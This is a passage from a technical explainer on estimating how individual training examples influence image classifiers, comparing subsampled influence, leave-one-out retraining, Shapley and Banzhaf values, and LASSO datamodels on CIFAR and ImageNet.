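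The difference of 0.8 points is small and comes from five training runs per setting. It is still notable because the removed group included many mislabelled and ambiguous pictures, and one might expect removing those to improve the model.

Large removals also change the scores of the examples that remain. When Carlini and colleagues deleted the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images most exposed to their privacy attack and retrained, other images became exposed. At a setting where the attack wrongly flags one in 10,000 images not used for training, it identified 1.5% of the training images before the deletion. Based on its earlier success on the remaining 45,000 images, that rate should have fallen to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as effective as before. An example's score therefore depends on the rest of the dataset, and the effect of deleting a third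 of ImageNet may not equal the sum of the individual effects.

### What the results suggest about rare examples

Feldman and Zhang designed these experiments to test an explanation of why networks memorize. Networks that fit nearly every training label often have the best test accuracy, even though learning the label of a mislabelled beetle seems useless. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains this by the long tail of rare cases in natural data.

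He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bees on flowers, bees in flight and bees seen from straight ahead. A few are common and many are rare. A large dataset of n images will contain exactly one example of some subpopulations. If such a subpopulation makes up around 1/n of all images, more of its members will appear in future data, and a model that has memorized the one example can classify them correctly. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the example gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner does best by memorizing in both. It also does best to memorize an unusual example whose label might be wrong, as long as the given label is still the most likely one.

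Feldman makes the cost of not memorizing exact in a simplified model where each subpopulation is a single point:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training data. He works through the case of 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the most common. Each example that is the only one from its subpopulation adds about 0.47/n to the error if the model fails to fit it. About 17% of the training examples are of this kind, so a learner that does not memorize them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%.

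The theory predicts that many memorized training examples should each raise accuracy on particular test examples, and the CIFAR-100 pairs match that prediction closely. One of Feldman and Zhang's reviewers objected that a truly rare training image should hardly ever have a match in the test set, so the pairs may exist only because near-duplicates ended up in both the training and test data.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 3.3% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figure is close to the 8.88% of test images that appear in Feldman and Zhang's pairs, so the concern is serious.

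The argument about matches is weaker, however, because the theory does not require most rare images to have a match. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has about an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images. Only 964 of the 18,099 memorized CIFAR-100 images, about 5%, have a match in the test set. Feldman and Zhang judged by visual inspection that most pairs are not near-duplicates, but they report no removal test on a deduplicated version of the data.

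*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* comes closer to such a test by training networks with a penalty that discourages the last layers from storing details of individual images. The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, but lowered it less on a version with the duplicated test images replaced. Duplicates therefore explain part of the benefit of memorization on CIFAR-100, but not all of it.

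On ImageNet, the same penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. This is compatible with the removal experiment, because deleting an image removes everything a network could learn from it, including features it shares with other images, while the penalty leaves the image in the training set. Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet result therefore shows that images with high self-influence are useful to train on, but not that the network has to memorize them to benefit. The penalty also pushed some memorization into earlier layers instead of eliminating it.

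Results with less training data support Feldman's explanation more. The penalty no longer helped networks trained on smaller fractions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

Memorizing rare training examples may also improve predictions on test images that don't closely resemble them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves that a linear model can predict accurately on new combinations of features it saw only once in training. In the paper's experiments with small image networks, this worked only when the network processed each part of the input separately before combining the results. A training example that helps a little on many such combinations could have too small an effect on any one test image to reach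 the 0.15 threshold.

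## How does the estimate differ from removing one example from the full dataset?

The subsample-and-retrain estimate has two sources of error as a measure of leave-one-out influence. The first is random error, which shrinks as the number of trained models T grows. The second arises because the estimator measures influence in training sets of αn examples rather than the full n. This second error shrinks only as α grows, regardless of how many models are trained.

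The test accuracies of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 models give a rough estimate of the average difference in self-influence. Average self-influence is roughly one minus the accuracy on images outside the training set. Accuracy was 72.3% with 35,000 training images and about 76% with all 50,000, so the average score is about 0.28 at α = 0.7 and 0.24 for leave-one-out. The gap of 0.04 is small, but it is more than twice the worst-case standard deviation (0.014) of a self-influence estimate from 4,000 models. The gap can be far larger for particular examples.

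### Interchangeable copies

Suppose a model gets a query right whenever its training set contains at least one of k + 1 equivalent examples, and wrong otherwise. The examples might be copies of one photograph under different file names.

If k is at least 1, removing one copy from the full dataset leaves another, so the model still gets the query right. The leave-one-out influence of every copy is exactly 0. In a random subset, adding a copy changes the answer only if all k others are missing. Each of them is missing with a probability of about 1 − α, so

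subsampled influence ≈ (1 − α)^k

| Other copies (k) | Leave-one-out | α = 0.7 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.39 |

Adding one duplicate of an example reduces its leave-one-out influence from 1 to 0, while its subsampled influence declines gradually as duplicates are added. At α = 0.7, an image with one duplicate can have a self-influence of 0.3, which is above Feldman and Zhang's memorization threshold of 0.25. The image then counts as memorized even though a model trained on the rest of the full dataset, which includes the duplicate, would label it correctly.

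Which estimate is useful depends on the decision. If a photographer asks for one picture to be deleted but a copy stays in the data, the retrained model will behave as before, and leave-one-out influence correctly predicts this.

The zeros are misleading for someone cleaning the dataset. If the same mislabelled picture of a beetle appears twice, each copy has a leave-one-out self-influence of 0. A search for label errors based on leave-one-out would therefore miss both, although deleting both would correct the model's answer. At α = 0.7 each copy scores about 0.3, so both can be flagged as possible errors. Subsampled influence is also more useful for tracing a model's behaviour to its training pictures, since a picture is still a source of that behaviour even if another would have had the same effect.

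Pruthi and colleagues object to retraining because deleting one of two near-identical examples changes nothing. This objection applies fully to leave-one-out but only partly to subsampled influence. At α = 0.7, the estimator works for pairs and, less well, for triples. In a group of six copies, each has an influence of 0.002, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 4,000 models.

### What the choice of α changes

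Leave-one-out influence is smaller than subsampled influence when an example has copies that can replace it, but larger when the example helps only in combination with others. Suppose a model gets a query right only if it was trained on both example i and one particular partner. The full dataset always contains the partner, so the leave-one-out influence of i is 1. A random subset contains the partner with probability of about α, so the subsampled influence of i is about α. If i requires five partners, its subsampled influence is about α⁵, which is 0.17 at α = 0.7 and 0.00001 at α = 0.1. The bee photographed from straight ahead may be such an example, because it can help only if the training set also has enough ordinary pictures of bees for the model to recognise them at all.

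Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *Datamodels* about which effects each value of α reveals. For each query, they fit a linear function that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. An example's weight in this function corresponds to its influence.

The first case is a typical image, such as a plane against a blue sky. With α close to 1, every subset contains plenty of similar planes, so the output hardly varies and the fit gives each plane almost no weight, even if the planes together have a large effect. With a smaller α, some subsets lack many of these planes, so the output varies and the fit can divide the effect among them.

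Their other case is an unusual image that models classify correctly only because of a few training images. With a small α, most of the data is missing from every subset, and the fit may spread the variation in output over many absent images. With a large α, models classify the image correctly unless some of those few are missing, which makes them easy to identify. The best α should therefore be smaller for effects that come from large groups of examples than for effects that come from a few.

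Ilyas and colleagues support this with a toy nearest-neighbour classifier, in which a smaller α spreads the weight over a wider neighbourhood of the query. They also simulate linear regression on data with overlapping subpopulations. Small values of α gave better predictions for large subpopulations, while large values worked better for small ones. On CIFAR-10, the weights at α = 0.1 identified a set of near-duplicates of one test image that the weights at α = 0.5 missed. This fits the copies example, since each of ten interchangeable copies has an influence of 0.39 at α = 0.1 but only 0.002 at α = 0.5. For some other test images, the weights at α = 0.5 identified similar training images that those at α = 0.1 missed.

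This evidence is mostly illustrative, and Ilyas and colleagues say they lack a precise theory of what α does. They choose it by task. To predict the effect of removing chosen groups of images, they use α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on a dataset of satellite photographs, and to sort CIFAR-10 images into clusters they use 0.2. Estimates with a smaller α therefore measure a different effect from leave-one-out, rather than just approximating it less accurately, and for some purposes that effect is more useful.

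### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are game theory methods for dividing credit for a joint result among the members of a team. Researchers use them to value data by treating the training examples as the team and the model's performance as the result. Both are averages of the change in performance when example i is added to a set of other examples, but they give different weights to sets of different sizes.

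The Shapley value, as *Data Banzhaf* defines it, gives every size equal weight. In terms of subsampled influence it is

Shapley(i, q) = (1/n) · [infl_1(i, q) + infl_2(i, q) + … + infl_n(i, q)]

which amounts to averaging over all values of α. The last term alone is leave-one-out influence. For k + 1 interchangeable copies, the average of (1 − α)^k over all α between 0 and 1 is 1/(k + 1), so the copies share the credit equally and their shares add up to 1.

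The Banzhaf value weights every *set* equally. Most sets contain about half the data, so nearly all the weight falls on them. With n = 50,000, a randomly chosen set has a mean size of about 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 112. The Banzhaf value is therefore almost the same as subsampled influence at α = 1/2. For interchangeable copies, it is 2^−k.

At α = 1/2, Feldman and Zhang's influence is closely related to the Banzhaf value, which is the expected effect of adding an example to a uniformly random subset. This is because such subsets nearly always contain about half of the data. Feldman and Zhang mistake this quantity for the Shapley value and count the relationship as a further justification for their influence. The two values agree for a unique example and for a pair of copies, where each copy gets 1/2. With six copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.17 and a Banzhaf value of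 0.03, and with ten copies the values are 0.1 and 0.002.

The mix-up matters most to someone who wants to divide a fixed payment among the people who supplied the data. Shapley values always add up to the whole rise in accuracy from no data to all the data, a property that game theorists call efficiency. This is because the subsampled influences of all n examples at size m add up to n times the accuracy gained by enlarging a random training set from m − 1 examples to m, and averaging these sums over m gives the whole rise. Banzhaf values don't always add up to this total. For example, ten copies that together decide the answer to a query have Banzhaf values that add up to 0.02, so the people who supplied them would receive almost nothing.

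A drawback of efficiency is that the Shapley value mostly reflects training sets much smaller than the one in use. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rises from about 1% by guessing to 76% with all the data, and 71 of those 75 percentage points come from the first 70% of the images. Setting α = 0.7 is better for estimating how an example affects a model trained on nearly all the data.

The rest of Feldman and Zhang's justification still holds after the correction. Wang and Jia describe semivalues, a family of values that keep all the standard properties of the Shapley value except efficiency. One property they keep is that two examples that make the same difference to every set receive the same value. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are all semivalues. So is subsampled influence at any fixed subset size, because a semivalue may put all its weight on one size. In this sense, α =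 0.7 is as justified as α = 0.5. Wang and Jia also cite the argument that efficiency is unnecessary when only the ranking of examples matters, as in a search for bad data.

### Comparisons with real leave-one-out retraining

Training noise makes it hard to measure how far the two targets differ on real data. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, by their effect on a network's accuracy on held-out images. They ran the calculation five times with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values, so those rankings were close to random. For Banzhaf values it was 0.856. Only training noise varied between runs, so the Banzhaf figure doesn't reflect the additional error from drawing different subsets.

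Such noise makes leave-one-out values useless for many practical purposes. When Wang and Jia gave wrong labels to 10% of their CIFAR-10 data and flagged the lowest-valued tenth, only about 9% of the images flagged by leave-one-out were mislabelled, which is no better than picking at random. The Shapley value reached 15% and the Banzhaf value 22%, which is better but still poor. On Wind, a dataset with fewer than 1,000 examples, the Shapley value did better than the Banzhaf value, reaching 57% compared with 36%.

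Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest "safety margin" of any semivalue. This margin is the smallest change to the performance scores of all 2ⁿ subsets that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. It grows like 2^(n/2) for the Banzhaf value and stays constant for leave-one-out. This growth overstates the advantage, because if every subset's score is noisy, the total noise (measured, like the margin, as the length of a vector with 2ⁿ entries) also grows like 2^(n/2). The practical advantage is that the Banzhaf value averages over many models, while a leave-one-out value can depend on just two.

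Averaging can make leave-one-out useful as well. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* tests unrolled differentiation on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. This method differentiates through every step of training to calculate how the final model depends on the weight of one example. In individual runs, its predictions had almost no correlation with the outputs of models retrained without single examples. When the experimenters compared averages over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. They conclude that earlier failures to predict leave-one-out results may reflect noise in the retraining more than faults in the methods. But the network and dataset were small, and retraining with hundreds of seeds for every removed example would take a lot of computation on anything larger.

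*LoRIF* measured the effect of removing single sequences from a language model's training data, using 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small and a full dataset of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the paper trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models with one sequence removed from each. To reduce noise, all 51 models shared the same initial parameters and data order, and the batch that lost a sequence became smaller. The paper then averaged the change in loss over the seeds and compared it with the predictions of two gradient-based methods on 487 queries. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF, the method that the paper introduces, and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method. Both are clearly above zero but far from 1, which reflects both errors in the methods and any noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds.

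These last two experiments show that leave-one-out effects are measurable, but neither tests the subsample-and-retrain estimator. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) tested it for self-influence in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*. They trained one network on the full CIFAR-100 dataset and, for each of 150 randomly chosen images, another without that image. The resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.71 with subsampled estimates from 250 networks at α = 0.5.

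With one run per removal, the leave-one-out scores are very noisy, which limits how high the correlation can be. If each run recorded only right or wrong and the true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only 0.58 with the single-run results. The limit is higher if most true scores are near 0 or 1, or if the runs record probabilities, so a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with very close agreement but doesn't prove it. The correlation would also be the same if one set of scores were higher than the other by a constant amount, and the accuracy figures for CIFAR-100 suggest a gap of this kind.

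A better test is feasible for small images. Ilyas and colleagues can train a CIFAR-10 network on half the data in 17 seconds, so training on all of it should take about 34. Removing each of 150 images with 100 runs per removal, plus 100 runs on the full dataset, would take one processor about six days. The test would be most informative if it included images with known near-duplicates, because the two targets should differ most for those images. It could also measure train-test influence, which Kozal and colleagues did not compare.

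Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences", but they do not report a comparison with leave-one-out retraining. Their closest evidence is the drop in accuracy after they removed 964 influential training images, which shows that influence measured at α = 0.7 carries over to full-size training sets. But they removed the images together, so if two were substitutes for each other, accuracy would have fallen even though removing either one alone would have changed nothing. This can't explain most of the drop, because most of the affected test images were paired with only one training image among the selected pairs.

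The claim is easier to defend if it is about which estimates are more accurate with a feasible amount of computation. Suppose the quantities the two methods estimate differed by 0.04 for every image. Reducing the random error of direct leave-one-out estimates to the same size could take about 156 runs per image, or nearly eight million for all of CIFAR-100. With fewer runs, the subsampled estimates would often be closer to the true leave-one-out values than direct estimates, even though they estimate a different quantity. For an image with an exact duplicate, though, the subsampled estimate may be wrong by 0.3, while a single leave-one-out run gives the right answer. The claim is therefore plausible for images without close substitutes but false for duplicates.

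### A training procedure, not a particular model

Leave-one-out and subsampled influence are both limited by being averages over training runs. Ilyas and colleagues say the same of their fitted functions, which describe a whole class of models.

The owner of one trained model may also want to know whether removing a training example would have changed that model's prediction. In the earlier example, models get a test picture of a bee right 75% of the time when trained with a similar picture and 40% of the time without it. If one model trained with the similar picture gets the test picture right, these averages only bound the chance that the same run, with the same seed, would have failed without it. In every 100 runs, 75 succeed with the similar picture and at most 40 of those could still succeed without it, so at least 35 of the 75, or 47%, would fail. Only 60 in 100 runs fail without the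 picture, so at most 60 of the 75, or 80%, would fail. Averaging over more models cannot narrow this range. Settling the question for a particular model requires repeating its own training run without the picture and with everything else fixed, as in the single-model attribution that Ilyas and Engstrom study.

An average can also miss changes in the spread of a model's outputs. When the output is only right or wrong, the probability of a right answer determines the whole distribution, so Feldman and Zhang's estimates miss no such change for a single query. But the average of a continuous output, such as the loss, doesn't determine its spread. In a one-dimensional regression example from *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more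 from run to run.

The paper also ranks random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean output and by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members for the concrete network and 11% for a network trained on handwritten digits. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. So in these two small cases, a subset's effect on the mean is almost no help in identifying the data that make training unpredictable.

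The procedure includes the network's architecture. Feldman and Zhang made their main CIFAR-100 estimates with ResNet50, a 50-layer image network. They got similar results with the smaller ResNet18 and with two different designs, Inception and DenseNet. They suggest that the choice of architecture may matter little for self-influence as long as accuracy is similar, which fits the close link between self-influence and accuracy.

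Kozal and colleagues found larger effects. On CIFAR-100, self-influence scores were markedly lower for ResNet34 and ResNet50 than for ResNet18. This is puzzling because they report that the two deeper networks overfitted, and networks that fit their training data but do worse on unseen images should have higher self-influence. Widening ResNet18 raised the average score only at first, but kept increasing the number of images with the highest scores.

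How much of the network is retrained on each subset can affect the estimate more than the architecture does. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. The 4,000 resulting models had 75.8% accuracy, slightly higher than full networks trained on the same amount of data. Yet only 38 training images had a self-influence above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full networks. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, so even the models meant to exclude an image had partly learned from it. A low score from this shortcut is therefore weak evidence of how much the whole network depends on an image.

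An example's score also depends on the rest of the dataset. Kozal and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the first 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and computed self-influence for images from the first 10 classes each time. The scores rose as they added classes, although those images and the number of images per class stayed the same. Kozal and colleagues suggest that a network with fixed capacity has to learn more general features when there are more classes, and that these features fit fewer of the unusual images.

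Published influence scores are most likely to apply to another network if it trains on the same data and reaches similar accuracy. Someone who adds classes, removes duplicates or starts from a pretrained network changes the influence being estimated and would need to compute new scores.

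## Can regression get more out of the same trained models?

Feldman and Zhang compute differences between averages from their records of which examples each model saw and which queries it got right. In their work on datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues fit a regression to the same kind of data. The inputs indicate whether each training example was included, and the output is the trained model's result on one query.

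With unlimited models and subsets of half the data, least-squares regression gives the same answer as the difference of means. With a realistic number of models, a regression that sets most weights to zero predicts new models' outputs better. Recording a continuous output instead of whether the model was right or wrong also helps a lot.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted function a datamodel. It uses only the presence or absence of each training example and ignores its content. They make it linear:

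predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 otherwise. The weight θᵢ is the change in predicted output from including example i, whatever else is in the subset.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used the same trained models to fit 60,000 datamodels, one for each training and test image, each with 50,000 weights. When the query was a training image, they used only the models that had not trained on it, so its datamodel describes how the other training images affect it but leaves out its self-influence.

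The regression predicts each model's margin, which is its logit (raw score) for the correct class minus its highest logit for any other class. The margin is positive when the model is right, and its size reflects the model's confidence. Recording only whether the model was right loses the information about confidence. Over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly by every model or incorrectly by every model, so for those images a right-or-wrong record has no variation for the regression to fit.

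Ilyas and colleagues also checked which outputs suit least squares, which works best when the noise follows a normal distribution. They trained 200 models on one fixed subset and tested whether each output looked normally distributed across the models for each test image. Margins passed this test, while correctness, the loss and the probability of the correct class failed it for almost every image.

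### Why least squares gives the difference of means

Suppose each subset contains exactly half of the training examples. Let zᵢ be +1 if example i is in the subset and −1 if it is not, let y be the trained model's output, and let dᵢ be the mean of y over subsets with example i minus the mean over subsets without it. The regression predicts y as c + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ.

1. Each example is in half of the subsets, so the average of zᵢy is half the mean output with i minus half the mean output without it, which is dᵢ/2.
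2. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the least-squares weight wᵢ would equal this average. They are slightly correlated, because including one example leaves less room for the others. In every subset the z's sum to zero. Multiplying that sum by zᵢ and averaging gives 1 + (n − 1)r = 0, where r is the correlation between any two inputs, so r = −1/(n − 1).
3. At the least-squares solution, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every input. For example i this means that wᵢ + r × (the sum of the other weights) = dᵢ/2.
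4. Adding the same number to every weight changes no prediction, because the z's sum to zero. One can therefore choose the solution whose weights sum to zero, in which the other weights sum to −wᵢ. The condition becomes wᵢ × n/(n − 1) = dᵢ/2, so

wᵢ = (1 − 1/n) × dᵢ/2

For n = 50,000 the factor in brackets is 0.99998, so the weight is almost exactly half the difference of means. The half comes only from the coding, because including an example moves zᵢ from −1 to +1, which changes the prediction by 2wᵢ, or almost exactly dᵢ. Ilyas and colleagues state the same result with a slightly different constant because their proof miscalculates the correlation between inputs, but the difference is negligible for any large dataset.

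If each example instead enters the subset independently with probability 1/2, the inputs are uncorrelated and the weight is exactly half the difference. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* proves this and extends it to other inclusion probabilities by rescaling the inputs.

### What changes with a limited number of models

Regression and the difference of means become equivalent as the number of models grows. With few models, only regression corrects for examples that happen to appear together often in the random subsets.

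The earlier worked example had six training examples and eight models, and the differences of means for the query were 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Least squares gives 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, after doubling the weights to make them comparable. Example 4 rises from 0 to 0.5. Its difference of means was lower because examples 1 and 3, which are both helpful, were each used to train only one of the four models trained on example 4, but three of the four trained without it.

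The regression also reproduces all eight results exactly, predicting that a model is right if it saw two of examples 1, 3 and 4 and wrong if it saw one. But a formula with six adjustable numbers can easily match eight results by chance. This overfitting is a serious problem with 50,000 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly when there are fewer than 50,000 models.

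Ilyas and colleagues deal with this by using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. It minimises

(average squared prediction error) + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem if a query depends noticeably on only a few training examples. For each query, 100 values of λ were tested on 50,000 models kept out of the fit, and the best value was then used to refit the datamodel on all the models.

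The LASSO penalty matters more than the number of models. Without it, a regression on 300,000 models predicted new outputs worse than LASSO did on 10,000. In theory, sparsity also greatly reduces the number of models needed. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* proves that if only k of the n training examples matter, LASSO needs on the order of k log n models. For k = 50 and n = 50,000, k log n is about 540, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

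The LASSO penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* shows that, with unlimited models and each training example included independently, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets those that would cross zero to zero. LASSO weights are therefore better for prediction and for finding important examples than for measuring the exact size of an influence.

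### How much each change contributes

Ilyas and colleagues compared four estimators on CIFAR-10 by how well each predicted the outputs of models trained on unseen subsets. For a difference of means, the prediction is the sum of the estimated influences of the examples in the subset. The AUC in the last column is the chance that a model with the right answer to the query has a higher predicted output than a model with the wrong answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

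| Estimator | Models (T) | Output | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

Between the first two rows, four times as many models nearly double the correlation. This is what one would expect if random error in the 50,000 estimates dominates the predictions. Let s be the share of the variance in single-run outputs that the best linear function of the subset could explain. At α = 1/2, the correlation for a difference of means should then be about

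s / √(s + n/T)

Setting s = 0.04 reproduces the 0.028 in the first row and predicts 0.054 for the second, close to the measured 0.053. Even with an unlimited number of models, the correlation would rise only to √0.04, or 0.2.

Switching from right-or-wrong results to margins quadruples the correlation to 0.213. Part of this increase comes from an easier target, because right-or-wrong results are coarser. The AUC avoids this problem because it tests all four estimators on right and wrong answers. It rises from 0.555 to 0.653, so margins are better even for predicting correctness. In the formula, a correlation of 0.213 corresponds to s = 0.175, more than four times the value for right-or-wrong results.

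LASSO then raises the correlation to 0.320 with the same models and the same output, and reduces the mean squared error from 2.052 to 1.382. By the formula, a difference of means would need about 400,000 models to reach 0.320, roughly four times as many as LASSO used. Ordinary least squares would not have achieved this, because at T = 100,000 its weights would have about 1.65 times the variance of the differences of means. It would become more precise than the difference of means only above about 290,000 models. These figures are rough because they treat the average over test images as if it were a single query.

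The correlation of 0.320 is low partly because training noise limits how high it can be. Vary and colleagues estimated that, for a typical CIFAR-10 query and the same type of network, training noise contributes 3.43 times as much variance to the margin as the choice of subset does. The choice of subset therefore accounts for only 1/4.43 of the variance, or 23%, so even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of about 0.48 with single training runs. The LASSO datamodels reach about two-thirds of that.

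Ilyas and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual margins. They averaged over 100 models for each subset, which removes nearly all of the training noise. They also pooled all the test images, so much of the correlation comes from some images being easier than others. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a datamodel can predict how changing the training data affects a single image.

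### Finding the largest influences

The 0.028 in the first row is consistent with the evidence that Feldman and Zhang's largest estimates are real. A high-influence pair can be found if its own estimate stands out, whereas predicting the output for a whole subset requires adding up thousands of estimates.

With 25,000 models and subsets of half the data, each estimated influence on a right-or-wrong result has a standard deviation of at most 0.0063. An influence of 0.15 is 24 times as large, so it is easy to detect. However, a prediction for a whole subset combines the errors of all 50,000 estimates. Together, these errors can have a standard deviation of about 0.71, while the result itself can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

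If only that one example influenced the query, the predictions would correlate with the results at just 0.016. Setting the other 49,999 estimates to zero would raise the correlation to 0.15, the best possible for that query. LASSO automatically sets many estimates to zero, which explains why it predicts so much better without estimating the largest influences any better.

Removal experiments confirm that large datamodel weights identify important images. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal from the full dataset would make models misclassify the test image on average. For each set size they tried, they removed the images with the highest weights and retrained 20 times. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough,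 while the best of the alternatives they tried, which included influence functions and TracIn, needed more than 600. When they enlarged each estimated set by 20% for safety and removed it, models misclassified 92% of the test images.

The weights close to zero were also informative, since removing up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with zero weight had a negligible effect on the margin.

### What a linear model misses

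Training more models and reducing noise cannot correct the error that comes from using a linear function. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* describes this error exactly for subsets that include each example independently.

Let f be the expected output for a given subset, averaged over training noise. With an inclusion probability of 1/2 and the ±1 coding, any such function, however complicated, can be written as

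f = c₀ + (terms cᵢzᵢ) + (terms cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ) + (terms with three or more z's)

This is a Fourier expansion, and the c's are its coefficients. The constant c₀ is the average output. The first-order coefficient cᵢ is half the average influence of example i. The second-order coefficient cᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of example i depends on whether example j is present, and higher-order coefficients do the same for larger groups.

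These terms are uncorrelated with one another across random subsets, so the best linear fit keeps the constant and the first-order terms unchanged and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. The same holds for other inclusion probabilities, with the z's shifted and rescaled.

The earlier cases of interchangeable copies and of examples that help only in combination show what this means. With two photographs in each case, and an output of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expansions are:

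- Either copy is enough: f = ¾ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ − ¼z₁z₂
- Both photographs are necessary: f = ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂

The first-order coefficients are identical, so each photograph has an average influence of 1/2 in both cases. Substitutes and complements differ only in the sign of the last term, which a linear datamodel drops. The linear datamodel explains two-thirds of the variance in either case, but only 16% with five interchangeable copies and 1% with ten.

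The average influences are correct as averages whether or not the examples interact. But adding them up accurately predicts the result of training on a particular subset only if the higher-order coefficients are small.

The choice of output affects how large these coefficients are. In the paper's example, the probability of a right answer to a query follows an S-shaped curve as the number of related training pictures increases. Once the probability is near 1, another picture hardly changes it, so the effect of each picture depends on how many others are present. The logarithm of the odds of a right answer rises by exactly the same amount with each picture. The margin is closely related to these log odds, which may be one reason linear datamodels fit margins better than right-or-wrong results.

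### Noise stability

One can estimate the error of the best linear fit without computing the fit, by measuring how much the output changes when part of the training set changes. The procedure draws a random subset and builds a second one from it. Each example keeps its status (in or out) with probability ρ and is otherwise redrawn at random, so the two subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0.

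One then trains a model on each subset, multiplies the two models' outputs on the query, and averages the product over many such pairs. This average is the noise stability, h(ρ). "Noise" here means the random change to the training set, not training noise, which averages out of the product if the two training runs use independent seeds.

A first-order term contributes to the average in proportion to ρ, because one example has to keep its status. A second-order term contributes in proportion to ρ², because two examples do. In general,

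h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

where B₀ is the square of the average output and each later B is the sum of the squared coefficients of that order. At ρ = 1 this is the total of all the B's. The error of the best linear fit is therefore h(1) − B₀ − B₁.

For the two copies, h(ρ) = 9/16 + ρ/8 + ρ²/16. Measuring h at a few small values of ρ gives h(0) = 9/16 and the slope there, 1/8. Measuring it at ρ = 1 gives 3/4. Subtracting the first two numbers from the third leaves 3/4 − 9/16 − 1/8 = 1/16, which is the square of the missing coefficient.

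The paper proves that on the order of 1/ε³ models are enough to estimate the linear fit's error to within ε, regardless of the number of training examples, n. Ordinary regression could need on the order of n/ε² models for the same estimate. For ε = 0.1 and n = 50,000, that is 1,000 models versus five million, ignoring constant factors. The paper's procedure needs fewer because it estimates only how well a linear function can fit, without finding the function's weights.

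When the paper applied this to the margins of 1,000 test images, almost half had an error below 10%. But the paper divides the error by h(1), which includes the squared average output, so the error can be low even when the fit explains little of the variation across subsets. If a margin averages 5 and has a standard deviation of 1 across subsets, predicting 5 every time gives an error of 4%. For the two copies, the linear fit misses a third of the variance, but its error by this measure is 8%.

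The same choice probably also explains much of the paper's finding that linear fits are best for images that models classify confidently, rightly or wrongly, and worst for images near the decision boundary. The average margins of confidently classified images are far from zero, which reduces the error on this scale even if the linear fit explains little of the variation. Dividing the error by the variance across subsets, h(1) − B₀, would better test how close to additive the effects of training examples are.

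### Adding interactions

A regression can include terms for pairs of examples, but 50,000 examples form 1.25 billion pairs. Most work on nonlinear datamodels therefore uses a few dozen groups of training data instead of individual examples.

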